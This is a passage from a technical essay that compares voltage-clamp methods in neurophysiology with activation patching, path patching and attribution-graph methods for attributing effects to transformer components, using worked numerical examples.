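A nerve cell whose voltage is not held fixed lacks this property. *System identification of biophysical neuronal models* (2020), by the same three researchers, treats the channels as a system with voltage as input and current as output. This system has fading memory, meaning that two voltage records that agree over the recent past produce nearly the same current now, even if they differed long ago. Connecting the channels to the membrane's capacitance destroys the fading memory, because the current then changes the voltage that controls the channels. The complete cell can fire rhythmically or even behave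 chaotically.

For a command voltage *r*, the clamp's feedback is

*I*<sub>app</sub> = *γ*(*r* − *V*)

The gain *γ* is the current supplied per millivolt of error, so it has the units of a conductance. Normally current is the neuron's input and voltage is its output. The clamp swaps the two, which gives access to what control theorists call the inverse system. Burghi and colleagues prove that this inverse is stable even for a spiking neuron, and that a high enough gain makes the membrane and amplifier together contracting.

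Their proof starts from the two halves of the system. If the gating variables could not move, raising the voltage would always increase the outward current, which would push the voltage back down. If the voltage could not move, the gating variables would settle. Instability can arise only from the loop between them, in which the voltage moves the gates and the gates change the current. A high gain weakens this loop because the amplifier opposes any change in voltage that the gates begin to cause. The loop is weak enough if

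*γ* > (*C*/*λ*) *σ*²

where *λ* is a rate at which the gating variables are guaranteed to settle and *σ* is an upper limit on the strength of the coupling between the gates and the voltage.

The inequality guarantees stability but greatly overstates the gain required. The minimum gain it gives depends on how one measures the distance between two states of the membrane. For the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a simple measure gave 510 million mS/cm² and a better one gave 2,700 mS/cm². In simulations, a gain of 50 mS/cm² was enough for the model to settle at the same voltage from every starting voltage tried.

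A clamp can be stable but inaccurate. At a gain of 50 mS/cm², a membrane current of 1 mA/cm² would leave the voltage 20 mV away from the command. This difference matters a great deal in the many experiments where only the command is known, but it does not harm Burghi and colleagues' method, which uses the actual membrane potential and assumes that the experimenter can measure it without error.

Once the clamp controls the voltage, researchers can sometimes separate the currents without drugs or changes of solution. Burghi and colleagues simulated three neurons, each containing two or three of four possible channel types, while the command voltage varied randomly. They then fitted all four types to each record. The estimated conductances of the missing channels tended towards zero and the others towards their true values. This worked because the channel types had different time courses and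 the fit used the correct gating equations for each. The fit could not have distinguished two types with identical gating, and the exact equations for real channels are rarely known.

Evidence from living cells also shows that the clamp stabilises states in which a free cell would not stay. In *Observing hidden neuronal states in experiments*, Amakhin, Chizhov and colleagues (2023) recorded from neurons in slices of the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. They raised the command voltage slowly, by about 1.8 mV per second, and measured the current. Separately, they slowly changed the applied current and let the voltage move. Over a range of currents the free cells fired repeatedly, but the clamp traced a continuous curve of steady voltages through the same range. These are also steady states of the free cell, but they are unstable because any small disturbance would carry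 the voltage away.

### Membrane far from the electrode

The equations above use a single voltage for the whole membrane. This was reasonable for the squid fibre because Hodgkin and Huxley's wire ran along the whole clamped stretch. Most nerve cells have branches called dendrites that are too thin for a wire to run through, and experimenters usually clamp only the cell body, through a glass pipette. Each stretch of dendrite then has its own voltage, a problem physiologists call poor space clamp.

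The voltage in the dendrites can differ greatly from the voltage at the clamped cell body. *Overcoming the space clamp effect* (Wang, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2025) simulated a pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, with its cell body held at −60 mV. The dendrites differed from the cell body by up to 20 mV.

Poor space clamp can make independent channels appear to influence each other. Poleg-Polsky and Diamond (2011) demonstrated this in *Imperfect Space Clamp Permits Electrotonic Interactions between Inhibitory and Excitatory Synaptic Conductances*, using a simulated neuron with 300 excitatory and 300 inhibitory synapses, the contacts where other cells release chemicals that open channels. The excitatory channels had an equilibrium potential of 0 mV and the inhibitory channels −60 mV. Holding the cell at −60 mV should therefore leave the inhibitory channels with no driving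 voltage, so that the clamp records only excitatory current.

With the excitatory synapses active alone, the average current was −0.18 nanoamperes (nA). With both kinds active it was −0.13 nA, about 28% smaller, although the inhibitory synapses should not have affected it. The excitatory synapses had depolarised the dendrite around them, where the clamp was weak. This gave nearby inhibitory channels a driving voltage, and their outward current cancelled part of the excitatory current before it reached the cell body. A physiologist who trusted the clamp would probably have concluded that inhibition was reducing the release of the excitatory chemical, even though the model contained no such mechanism.

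How well the clamp isolated the excitatory current depended on where the inhibitory synapse was. In a test with one synapse of each kind, placing the inhibitory synapse next to the excitatory one reduced the fast part of the excitatory current by 16%. Placing it on the cell body, or on a dendrite on the far side of the cell body, did not reduce the current. Any electrical influence between the two dendrites had to pass through the clamped point, while influence between synapses on the same dendrite did not have to.

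The same simulations suggest a way to detect the problem. Poleg-Polsky and Diamond recorded the currents from excitation alone, from inhibition alone and from both together at a series of holding voltages. If the clamp had isolated the two inputs, the combined currents would have equaled the sum of the separate ones. They did not, and conductances calculated from the combined currents were more than 25% too low. But an experimenter can make this comparison only when they can activate each input separately, and a real interaction between the inputs would also keep the currents from adding up.

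*Voltage Clamp Errors During Estimation of Concurrent Excitatory and Inhibitory Synaptic Input* (To, Honnuraiah and Stuart, 2022) showed that the usual calculation could give a negative inhibitory conductance, which is physically impossible, when the inhibitory synapses were far from the cell body. It could also produce a correlation between excitation and inhibition when the true conductances were uncorrelated, an error that is more dangerous because it looks plausible. Checking the estimates against the cell's behaviour did not reveal the errors, because feeding the estimated conductances back into the cell body reproduced its voltage response faithfully even though the true conductances in the dendrites were larger.

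For a single weak synapse on a dendrite, Wang and colleagues derive how much the distance distorts the reading. Measure voltages from the resting potential, and let *K* be the fraction of the voltage at the cell body that reaches the synapse. The same fraction of the synaptic charge travels back. On average over the event, the inward current measured at the cell body is

measured current = *K* × *g* × (*E* − *KV*)

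where *g* is the synapse's conductance, *E* its equilibrium potential and *V* the voltage at the cell body. The usual method assumes that *K* is 1. Suppose that *K* is really 0.5, *g* is 1 nanosiemens (nS) and *E* is 65 mV:

| Cell body (mV above rest) | Synapse (mV above rest) | Current at synapse (pA) | Current at cell body (pA) | Conductance by the usual method (nS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65 | 32.5 | 0.50 |
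| 20 | 10 | 55 | 27.5 | 0.61 |

*Illustrative values. The true conductance is 1 nS in both rows.*

Both estimates are far too low. They also disagree, which shows that something is wrong, because this conductance does not depend on voltage. The disagreement contains enough information to correct the error. Plotted against *V*, the measured current is a straight line with slope −*K*²*g* and intercept *KgE*, so

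*g* = intercept² / (−slope × *E*²)

In the example, the slope is −0.25 and the intercept is 32.5, which gives the correct 1 nS. In Wang and colleagues' simulated neuron, the usual method had an average error of 26% for excitatory synapses and 32% for inhibitory ones, and more than 60% for distant excitatory synapses. The correction reduced the average errors to about 10%. The correction does not extend to many simultaneous inputs, so the researchers estimate their combined effect at the cell body instead.

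Improving the clamp itself is harder. Experimenters have filled cells with caesium to try to reduce the leak through the membrane, which should help the voltage spread further, but *Determination of effective synaptic conductances using somatic voltage clamp* reports that experiments found little improvement.

A cell's neighbours can cause a similar error. Some nerve cells are connected by gap junctions, channels that let current pass directly from one cell to the next. Clamping one cell leaves its neighbour's voltage free to change. The models in *Effect of Electrical Coupling on Ionic Current and Synaptic Potential Measurements* (2005) gave errors as high as 90% for small voltage-gated currents. Better space clamp within the clamped cell made these errors worse, because the clamp still had poor control over the voltage on the other side of the junction.

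### Resistance in series with the membrane

Even a small round cell may not be at the command voltage. The amplifier's current has to pass through the narrow tip of the pipette, and this series resistance uses up part of the voltage:

membrane potential = command − series resistance × current

A current of 5 nA through 10 megohms (MΩ) produces an error of 50 mV. Modern amplifiers compensate by estimating this error and adding most of it to the command voltage. With 80% compensation, the error falls to 10 mV if the resistance estimate is right. If the estimate is 9 MΩ when the true value is 10, the amplifier compensates for only 7.2 MΩ and leaves an error of 14 mV. Experimenters avoid full compensation because the correction is a form of positive feedback, and too much makes the voltage oscillate.

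An error of 10 mV is enough to spoil the separation of two currents. In the Hodgkin–Huxley model, the steady potassium current is about 0.6 mA/cm² at −30 mV and 1.0 mA/cm² at −20 mV. Suppose the command is −30 mV, but a large, sustained inward current shifts the membrane to −20 mV. Blocking the inward current with a drug returns the membrane to −30 mV, so the potassium current also falls. The difference between the records before and after the block then includes both changes, even if the drug acted on only one channel.

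This error is difficult to observe directly because the same pipette supplies the current and measures the voltage. Lei, Clark and colleagues therefore built an electronic circuit that imitated a cell and used a second amplifier to measure its true "membrane" voltage (*Resolving Artifacts in Voltage‐Clamp Experiments with Computational Modeling*, 2025). A mathematical model of the clamp predicted the measurements almost perfectly for compensation of up to 80%.

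They then used the model to study the sodium current of heart muscle cells. Sodium current flows inward, so series resistance makes the membrane less negative than the command. The channels open at commands that would otherwise be too negative to open them, and the reduced driving voltage makes the largest currents smaller. Even with a series resistance of only 0.5 to 2 MΩ and 80% compensation, the peak of the current-voltage curve shifted by −13 mV and shrank by 30%.

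Averaging over more cells does not remove this error, because it is in the same direction in nearly every cell. In simulations of smaller cells, Lei and colleagues found much the same bias in averages of 5, 25 and 75 cells. The error bars did not include the true values.

The bias can also look like a biological effect. Lei and colleagues simulated a drug that only reduced the sodium conductance. The smaller current caused a smaller voltage error, so the recorded curve shifted by about 10 mV from the drug-free curve, as if the drug had changed the voltage at which the channels opened. Comparing treated and untreated cells does not cancel the clamp error when the treatment changes the size of that error.

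In the simulations of *Computer modeling of whole-cell voltage-clamp analyses to delineate guidelines for good practice*, currents of up to 10 nA with a series resistance of 5 MΩ hardly altered the activation curve of a cardiac potassium channel, but sodium channels were much more sensitive. The direction of the current probably explains part of this difference. An outward potassium current makes the membrane more negative than the command voltage, which tends to close the channels and limits the error. An inward sodium current makes the membrane more positive, which opens more sodium channels and increases the error, sometimes enough to cause the delayed spikes described earlier.

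One test for series resistance error is to reduce the current, for example by lowering the sodium concentration. The voltage at which a channel opens should not depend on how much current the whole cell passes. If the measured opening voltage changes with the current, series resistance is a likely cause.

### A second shared variable

Even a perfect voltage clamp can fail to isolate the channels if they influence each other through something other than voltage. The best-known example is calcium. Many nerve cells have calcium channels that open when the membrane depolarises, and some of their potassium channels open in response to calcium inside the cell. In the gating equation for these potassium channels, the target depends on both voltage and calcium concentration. Because the concentration depends on the calcium current, the calcium channels still affect the potassium channels when the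 clamp holds the voltage fixed.

Suppose that at some moment a clamped cell has a calcium current of −0.3 nA, a calcium-activated potassium current of +0.5 nA and another potassium current of +1.0 nA, for a total of +1.2 nA. The experimenter adds cadmium to block the calcium channels. Calcium stops entering, the calcium-activated potassium channels close, and the total falls to +1.0 nA. Subtracting the second record from the first gives a "calcium current" of +0.2 nA, although the real current was inward and larger.

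In this example the wrong sign reveals the mistake, since calcium flows inward at all ordinary voltages. If the calcium-activated potassium current had been +0.1 nA, the subtraction would have given −0.2 nA, which is wrong by a third but looks reasonable. The error also depends on which channels the experimenter blocks first. If the experimenter blocks all the potassium channels before adding cadmium, the second subtraction gives the correct −0.3 nA.

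This problem can occur even when the clamp records are stable and repeatable, with no trace of earlier steps. Cells bind calcium and pump it out, so its concentration settles after a voltage step and later returns to normal. The forgetting condition can therefore hold while one channel still controls another, which violates the condition that channels act on each other only through the voltage.

The current–voltage curve often gives a clue that a potassium current depends on calcium as well as voltage. Calcium-activated potassium current grows as depolarisation opens the calcium channels, but shrinks at very positive voltages, where little calcium enters because its driving voltage is small. The total outward current can therefore rise, dip and rise again as the voltage increases, giving the curve an N shape. A potassium channel that depended on voltage alone would not normally produce the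 dip.

Experimenters can also hold the calcium concentration steady by filling the cell with a buffer, a substance that binds calcium as it enters. Or they can replace the calcium outside with barium, which passes through calcium channels but activates most of these potassium channels poorly. A buffer, like an imperfect space clamp, can leave parts of the cell uncontrolled. Some potassium channels sit so close to calcium channels that calcium reaches them before a slow buffer can bind it, even though the average concentration in the cell barely changes.

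Other ions can link channels in the same way. Sodium activates some potassium channels, which complicates experiments with tetrodotoxin. Potassium can build up in the narrow space just outside a fibre, which reduces the driving voltage for further potassium current. This buildup probably accounts for at least some of the slow decline in outward current that Hodgkin and Huxley could not explain.

### Drugs that block more than one channel

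Even if the channels are fully independent, the experimenter may get a false answer if the drug is less selective than assumed. The potassium channels that tetraethylammonium blocks, for instance, include some activated by calcium. Cadmium can reduce certain sodium currents as well as calcium currents.

Selectivity usually depends on concentration. In the simplest case, where one drug molecule blocks one channel,

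fraction blocked = concentration / (concentration + half-blocking concentration)

A drug that blocks two types of channel can't remove all of one current without also reducing the other. For example, a drug might have a half-blocking concentration of 1 micromolar for its intended target and 30 micromolar for another channel. At 10 micromolar, it blocks 91% of the target and 25% of the other channel. Lowering the concentration to 1 micromolar reduces the unwanted block to 3% but leaves half of the target working.

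The difference between records with and without the drug is then a mixture of two currents. If the two ions have different equilibrium potentials, the mixture reverses direction at a voltage that matches neither. Its time course may also change with the drug's concentration, because the proportions of the two currents change, whereas a pure difference current should mostly change in size. This check is imperfect because some drugs block a channel only after it opens, which alters the time course of even a single current.

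Drugs with overlapping targets can make independent channels appear to interact. Suppose a clamped cell has two independent outward currents, of 2 nA and 1 nA. Drug X removes all of the larger current and a quarter of the smaller one, for a total of 2.25 nA. Drug Y removes only the smaller current, 1 nA. The separate effects add up to 3.25 nA, but the two drugs together can remove only the 3 nA present. The 0.25 nA difference comes from the overlap between the drugs, so it can't show whether the channels affect each other.

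If the experimenter knows what fraction of each current a drug removes, they can separate the currents by solving a pair of equations like the ones Hodgkin and Huxley used for partial replacement of sodium. This requires the fractions to stay the same throughout the voltage step, and often they don't. A second drug with different side effects is usually a better check.

### A test for other systems

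Before attributing an effect to one part of a system, the experimenter should name every variable through which the parts can influence each other and check that the experiment holds each one fixed. For a branched nerve cell, these variables include the voltage in every branch and in any coupled neighbour, the calcium concentration near the channels, and the concentrations of other ions on both sides of the membrane.

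Checking whether a clamp works means measuring the clamped variable somewhere other than at the clamp. *Somatic Integration of Single Ion Channel Responses of α7 Nicotinic Acetylcholine Receptors* reports this test in neurons from the hypothalamus. The researchers placed two electrodes about 22 micrometres apart on the same cell body and clamped the voltage with one of them. Current through individual channels changed the voltage at the other electrode by an average of 0.22 mV, compared with 2.87 mV when neither electrode held the voltage. This was good evidence that the clamp controlled the voltage in the cell body, but the test did not measure the voltage in the dendrites.

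If a variable on the list is still free to change, the experimenter can hold it fixed too, or show that it changes too little to matter. Otherwise the measured effect comes from both the part and whatever that variable allowed to change. For a transformer, the list starts with the residual stream at every layer and token position that the clamped component can affect.

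## Choosing which parts of a network to hold

The channels in a patch of membrane influence one another mainly through the membrane voltage, which the voltage clamp holds fixed. A transformer has no single variable that links its components in this way. When an experimenter changes one component, every later component that reads the residual stream may respond, so the experimenter has to decide which responses to allow. Researchers make this choice in at least four ways, which can give completely different results for the same component.

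### Matching the parts of the two systems

The residual stream corresponds to the membrane potential, and the vector that a component adds to the stream corresponds to an ionic current.

| Membrane | Transformer |
|---|---|
| Membrane potential | Residual stream |
| Ionic current | Vector that a component adds to the stream |
| Dependence of a conductance on voltage | Dependence of a component's output on the stream |
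| Time | Depth, counted in layers |
| Clamp amplifier | Code that overwrites an activation |

The summed outputs of a layer's components determine the change in the residual stream from one layer to the next, just as the summed currents determine how fast an unclamped voltage changes. But a channel responds to the voltage continuously, while a head computes its output once at each position per forward pass, and the next layer's heads have different weights.

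The match is exact within a single attention step. Programs usually stack the results of a layer's heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large matrix, which makes the heads look entangled. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, split that matrix into one block per head and showed that the product is a plain sum. If the experimenter holds the layer's input at *x*, then in GPT-2 small

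attention output = *h*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) + *h*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + … + *h*<sub>11</sub>(*x*)

Changing one head alters its own term and no other. Sodium and potassium currents at a fixed voltage behave in the same way.

Components are easier to separate in a network than in an axon. Hodgkin and Huxley needed two bathing solutions and three assumptions to split a total current in two, but a program can print all 144 head outputs from a run of GPT-2 small. A clamp can show what a later component would have done if an earlier one had written something else, which the printed outputs don't show.

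Overwriting an activation also avoids the lag and series resistance errors that physiologists face, because software replaces the stored numbers before the next step uses them. Only rounding noise remains. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, measured this noise by rerunning their cases in reverse order, in batches of 7 instead of 16. The noise mattered only for very small effects, such as those of early heads with no known role in the task.

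### Where the match ends

Unlike the voltage, the stream has many dimensions, with 768 in GPT-2 small and sometimes tens of thousands in large models. Each head reads and writes only a small part of that space, often 64 or 128 dimensions. Two heads can therefore write in separate directions and not interact at all, as Elhage and colleagues point out, though another pair may interact strongly.

The residual stream is awkward to clamp. Overwriting all 768 numbers at one position and layer controls everything that passes through that point, but it also replaces any information there about grammar and word order. Overwriting one head's output is more selective, but all the other terms added to the stream can still change.

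Normalisation also couples components that write in different directions. Suppose a stream has two numbers, and the model divides them by their root mean square without first subtracting the mean. Component A writes (3, 0), component B writes (0, 4), and the logit difference is the first number after normalisation. The divisor is √((9 + 16)/2), or 3.54, so the logit difference is 0.85. If B writes nothing, the divisor falls to 2.12 and the logit difference rises to 1.41. Removing B therefore raises the logit difference by two-thirds, even though B writes nothing in the direction that determines it.

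Attention weights are coupled in much the same way. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key and a value vector at each position it can attend to. Each position's score measures how well its key matches the query. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights, just as it turns logits into probabilities at the output. The head then uses the weights to mix the values.

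Suppose a name mover head gives "Mary" an attention score of 2 and the first "John" a score of 1, and ignores all other tokens. Its attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If removing the S-inhibition heads raises the score for "John" to 2, both weights become 0.50, although the score for "Mary" has not changed. If the head adds 4 to the logit difference per unit of weight on "Mary" and subtracts 4 per unit on "John", its contribution drops from 1.85 to zero.

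### Letting the later components recompute

The simplest design changes one component and leaves everything else alone. The experimenter runs the counterfactual prompt, stores the component's output, and puts that output into a run on the clean prompt. Every later component computes its response to the altered stream. The result is the total effect:

total effect = output with the component changed and everything downstream recomputed − clean output

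This design lets later components behave just as they would if the component had really produced the new output. It therefore correctly answers practical questions, such as what the model would output on this prompt if someone removed the head. The experimenter also doesn't have to decide which other components to hold.

But the total effect combines the effects of all routes. For example, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured a fall of 1.21 for S-inhibition head 8.6, but we can't tell from this figure whether the head writes the answer itself or influences another head that does.

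The name of the measured effect depends on what one treats as the cause. Giving one component its counterfactual value while the prompt stays clean measures a total effect of the component and an indirect effect of the prompt. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "natural indirect effect" of the prompt through that component.

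Measuring total effects takes one pass through the network per component, which requires a lot of compute for large models. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a faster approximation. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, which estimates every component's effect with only two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that this reduces compute about 30,000-fold when measuring every head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. The approximation is decent for single heads but bad for the whole residual stream, because it assumes that the output changes in proportion to the activation.

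The limit on the exact match also applies to Nanda's estimates. The estimates for the heads in layer 7 add up to the estimate for that whole attention layer. The estimates for a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 can't be added this way, because the estimate for the layer 7 head already includes any effect it has through the layer 8 head.

### Holding the later components

The second design changes the component but holds everything downstream at its clean value. This measures the direct effect, which includes only what the component itself contributes to the final sum. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, show that if the last normalisation factor also stays at its clean value, no second run is necessary:

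direct effect = (new output − clean output) · *d* / *σ*

Here *σ* is the normalisation factor, and *d* is the direction in the stream that raises "Mary" over "John", including the normalisation's fixed scaling. The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products.

This design is the closest of the four to a voltage clamp. Later components behave as if the stream had not changed, so the direct effects of different components add exactly, even across layers. For example, if changing one head lowers the logit difference by 0.5 and changing another lowers it by 0.3, changing both lowers it by 0.8.

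Researchers in causal inference studied the same quantity long before transformers existed. A drug might lower blood pressure and also act on the heart by another route. One can then ask how much the drug would change the risk of a heart attack if blood pressure stayed fixed. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland analysed such effects in 1992, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished two versions in 2001. The controlled direct effect fixes blood pressure at a value the investigator chooses, while the natural direct effect fixes it at the value each patient would have had without the drug.

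Kadu and colleagues draw the parallel with networks, where recomputing later components gives a total effect and clamping them gives a controlled direct effect. On a single prompt, holding later components at their clean values also gives Pearl's natural direct effect, because the clean run supplies the values they would have had without the intervention. Holding them at an average over many prompts gives only the controlled direct effect.

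Researchers can run a network on the same prompt any number of times, which an epidemiologist cannot do with a patient. McGrath and colleagues describe the difficulties of studying a network as almost the opposite of the usual ones. The causal structure is known down to the last parameter, but the variables have no obvious meaning.

A direct effect can miss important components entirely. Only what a component writes at the last token position can reach the next-token logits without passing through another head. The induction heads act at the second "John", several tokens earlier, so what they write there has zero direct effect by construction. In a 7-billion-parameter language model answering factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effects. In the very last layers, only the direct effect mattered, because few downstream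 components remained to respond.

How much the two designs' results differ depends on how much the later components change. Kadu and colleagues examined a pair of attention layers in each of 185 runs of GPT-2 small and two larger models. They reduced each layer's output to one number, its push towards one answer token over the other, and scaled it to unit variance. The later layer's number barely moved when they changed the earlier one, with a median slope of about 0.04. By this measure, holding the later layer gives nearly the same result as letting it recompute. However, the measure discards every other direction in the output, so a slope near zero doesn't show that the later layer was unaffected.

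### A toy case with a backup

Suppose a network has two components, *a* and *b*, and its output is

*y* = *a* + *b*, with *b* = max(0, 1 − *a*)

The second component is a backup that makes up any shortfall in the first. In the clean run *a* is 1, so *b* is 0 and *y* is 1. An experimenter then sets *a* to 0.

| Experiment | *a* | *b* | *y* | Change in *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
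| Set *a* to 0 and let *b* recompute | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Set *a* to 0 and hold *b* | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Change only the copy of *a* that *b* reads | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |

The total effect of losing *a* is 0, because *b* would replace it. The direct effect is −1, because *a* supplied the whole output in the clean run and *b* supplied none of it. These results would contradict each other only if both were taken to measure "the importance of *a*". The total effect is useful for deciding whether the network can do without *a*, and the direct effect for explaining how the network produced this particular output.

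The last row follows the remaining route, from *a* through *b* to the output. Its effect of +1 cancels the direct effect of −1, so the total effect is 0. The effects of the routes add up to the total because *y* is a simple sum, but they might not if a normalisation or a softmax came after them.

Measuring the direct effect can require a state that never occurs when the network runs freely. In the table, that state is *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, which the free-running network never reaches because *b* rises whenever *a* falls. Holding later components often produces such states. They are acceptable for working out what *a* contributed to a sum, but they are a poor guide to what the network would do.

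Even with both numbers, an experimenter can't identify the mechanism. McGrath and colleagues compare a backup with an eraser, a component that cancels what another component writes. In the toy case an eraser would be *b* = −*a*, so the clean run has *a* = 1, *b* = −1 and *y* = 0. Setting *a* to 0 changes *y* by 0 if *b* recomputes and by −1 if the experimenter holds *b*, the same changes as with a backup. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to look at *b*, which goes from 0 to 1 if it is a backup and from −1 to 0 if it is an eraser. Language models seem to contain both, and the backup name movers of GPT-2 small are an example of the first.

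### Path patching

The last row of the toy table is an example of path patching, which changes what a component sends along chosen routes and keeps the other routes clean. Wang and colleagues introduced it to find out which heads act on which. To measure how S-inhibition head 7.9 affects the logit difference through the query of name mover 9.9, for example, the experimenter makes four passes:

1. Run the counterfactual prompt and store the output of head 7.9.
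2. Run the clean prompt and store the outputs of all heads.
3. Run the clean prompt with head 7.9 at its counterfactual output and every other head held at its clean output. Record the query that head 9.9 would compute from the altered stream, without letting the query act.
4. Run the clean prompt again, changing nothing except that query. Let everything after it recompute, and read off the logit difference.

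In the third pass, the held heads block any route from head 7.9 through a head in layer 8. In the fourth pass, head 7.9 has its clean output again, so only the query can alter the result.

Wang and colleagues applied this procedure backwards from the output, averaging over more than 200 pairs of prompts each time. They first tested the direct route from each head to the logits. Only a few late heads had large effects: the three name movers and the two negative name movers. Head 8.6 was not among them, despite its large total effect. They then tested the routes into the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. Changing all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", which total effects alone could not have shown.

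A "direct" route in these experiments can pass through other components, depending on which ones are held. Wang and colleagues hold the heads but let the MLP layers and the normalisation recompute, so the route from head 7.9 to head 9.9 can pass through two MLP layers. McGrath and colleagues hold the MLP layers too. Two groups could therefore publish different direct effects for the same head on the same prompts and both be correct, so readers need to know which components were held to interpret the number.

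Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to any set of routes. Their example is a small network with two layers, *f*<sub>0</sub> and *f*<sub>1</sub>, whose output is

*G*(*x*) = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) + *x*) + *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) + *x*

The input *x* appears four times, once for each route to the output. They treat each appearance as a separate variable:

*f*<sub>1</sub>(*f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*<sub>3</sub>) + *x*<sub>2</sub>) + *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *x*<sub>0</sub>

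Giving *x*<sub>3</sub> the counterfactual input and the others the clean one changes only the route through both layers. An experimenter can use the same method to test a whole explanation at once, by giving the clean input to the routes included in the explanation and the counterfactual input to all the others. If the explanation is complete, the output should stay the same.

They used this method to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. In the text "I missed you so bad I missed you so", an induction head at the second "so" should find "bad", the token that followed the first "so", and predict it again. In the simplest account, the head's query and value each carry only the token at their own position, and its key carries the preceding token, supplied by a previous-token head in the first layer.

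| Input to the induction heads | Explained by the simplest account | Explained after adding routes |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

On this scale, 100% means the model's loss is unchanged on every example, and 0% means the explanation does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant. The added routes mostly run through first-layer heads that attend to their own position and so pass on more information about the same token. Even with these routes, the explanation left out half of the induction heads' effect. Measuring single heads could easily have failed to reveal this gap, because the explanation already included the right heads and lacked only some of their inputs.

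The main drawback is that there are too many routes to test them all. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a route can pass through one of 12 heads or skip attention, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, combinations without counting MLP layers and token positions. The experimenter therefore needs a hypothesis or a search like Wang and colleagues' to decide which routes to test. A search that starts from the largest effects can miss a route that matters only together with another.

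### Freezing attention and normalisation

The fourth design holds only the factors that make the computation nonlinear. Elhage and colleagues describe running a model twice. The experimenter records every head's attention weights on the first run, and the heads use those weights on the second, regardless of their new queries and keys. In a model without MLPs, and ignoring normalisation, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

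A physiologist does something similar by measuring the current immediately after a sudden voltage step. The gates have not had time to move, so the conductance has not changed and the current is proportional to the driving voltage. The measurement shows how the open channels conduct, but not what opens them.

Anthropic's attribution graphs apply this idea to complete language models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first dealt with the MLP layers, which are also nonlinear, by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate their outputs. The transcoder uses millions of learned features, of which only about a hundred are active at a typical token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

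For a given prompt they add the transcoder's remaining errors back as constants, and freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors at their clean values. The substitute then reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly on that prompt. Within it, the input to each feature is a sum:

input to a feature = sum over earlier sources of (source activation × fixed weight)

Each feature's input is a sum of contributions from other features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph. The only nonlinearity left is the threshold that the input must exceed before the feature becomes active.

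This design can therefore use a single set of frozen values to divide responsibility among hundreds of features, whereas path patching would need a new experiment for each route. For example, an 18-layer research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for that word's initial, and the initial features then promote the complete answer.

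A graph of the substitute is only a hypothesis about the original model, since the two may produce the same activations by different means. Ameisen and colleagues test this hypothesis by changing features in the original. But one feature writes to many layers, so the experimenter can count part of its effect twice. This happens if the experimenter adds the feature's contribution at both layer 2 and layer 3 when layer 3 already responds to the change at layer 2.

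Constrained patching prevents the effects of altering a feature from being counted twice. Researchers choose a range of layers and calculate in advance what the MLP outputs in that range should be, using only the clean values and the altered feature. They hold those outputs fixed so that nothing inside the range can respond to the change, then let the later MLP layers recompute. The alternative, iterative patching, also recalculates the features inside the range. This captures the knock-on effects, but errors can build up as the calculation repeatedly converts activations into features and back.

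The choice of range changes the measured effect. The "Analytics" features act mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond. If the range extends over those layers, the experiment holds the features that should pass the effect on, and the measured effect shrinks. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect, which is reasonable for checking that a connection exists but tends to exaggerate its strength.

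These tests are also easier to pass than they look, because while attention stays frozen, the direct influence of one feature on another is a fixed multiplication, which an experiment is almost bound to confirm. Effects further along the chain are more informative. Across 20 prompts, the influence that the graphs assigned to pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second feature of removing the first.

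A broader comparison was less favourable. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the substitute and the original and compared the resulting shifts in activations. One layer later, the shifts pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The discrepancies grew over further layers, especially in the size of the shifts, and they suspect that the frozen normalisation factors are the cause. They froze the attention weights in both models, so the comparison can't measure how much error frozen attention adds.

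### What frozen attention hides

A graph with frozen attention shows what information moved between tokens but not why the heads moved it. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this omission made the graphs "essentially useless". For example, one prompt contains "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph correctly traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the head attended there because the preceding word was also "Aunt".

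The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph attributed the answer "B" to the token "B" in the list of options, but did not show how the model picked 1945. Further experiments found features that mark a correct answer and play a crucial role, but the graph omitted them because they act by attracting attention.

Freezing the attention weights would badly distort an analysis of indirect object identification, because the S-inhibition heads work mainly by steering attention. In the example with scores of 2 and 1, the name mover's contribution would stay at 1.85 even without the S-inhibition heads, so those heads would get no credit.

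The graphs also show only features that are active on the prompt. In the toy case, *b* is 0 in the clean run, so a graph of that run would include *a* but not the backup, *b*. Ameisen and colleagues can add an inactive feature by hand, but they first have to suspect that it matters. Comparing two prompts that should activate different features is one way to find candidates.

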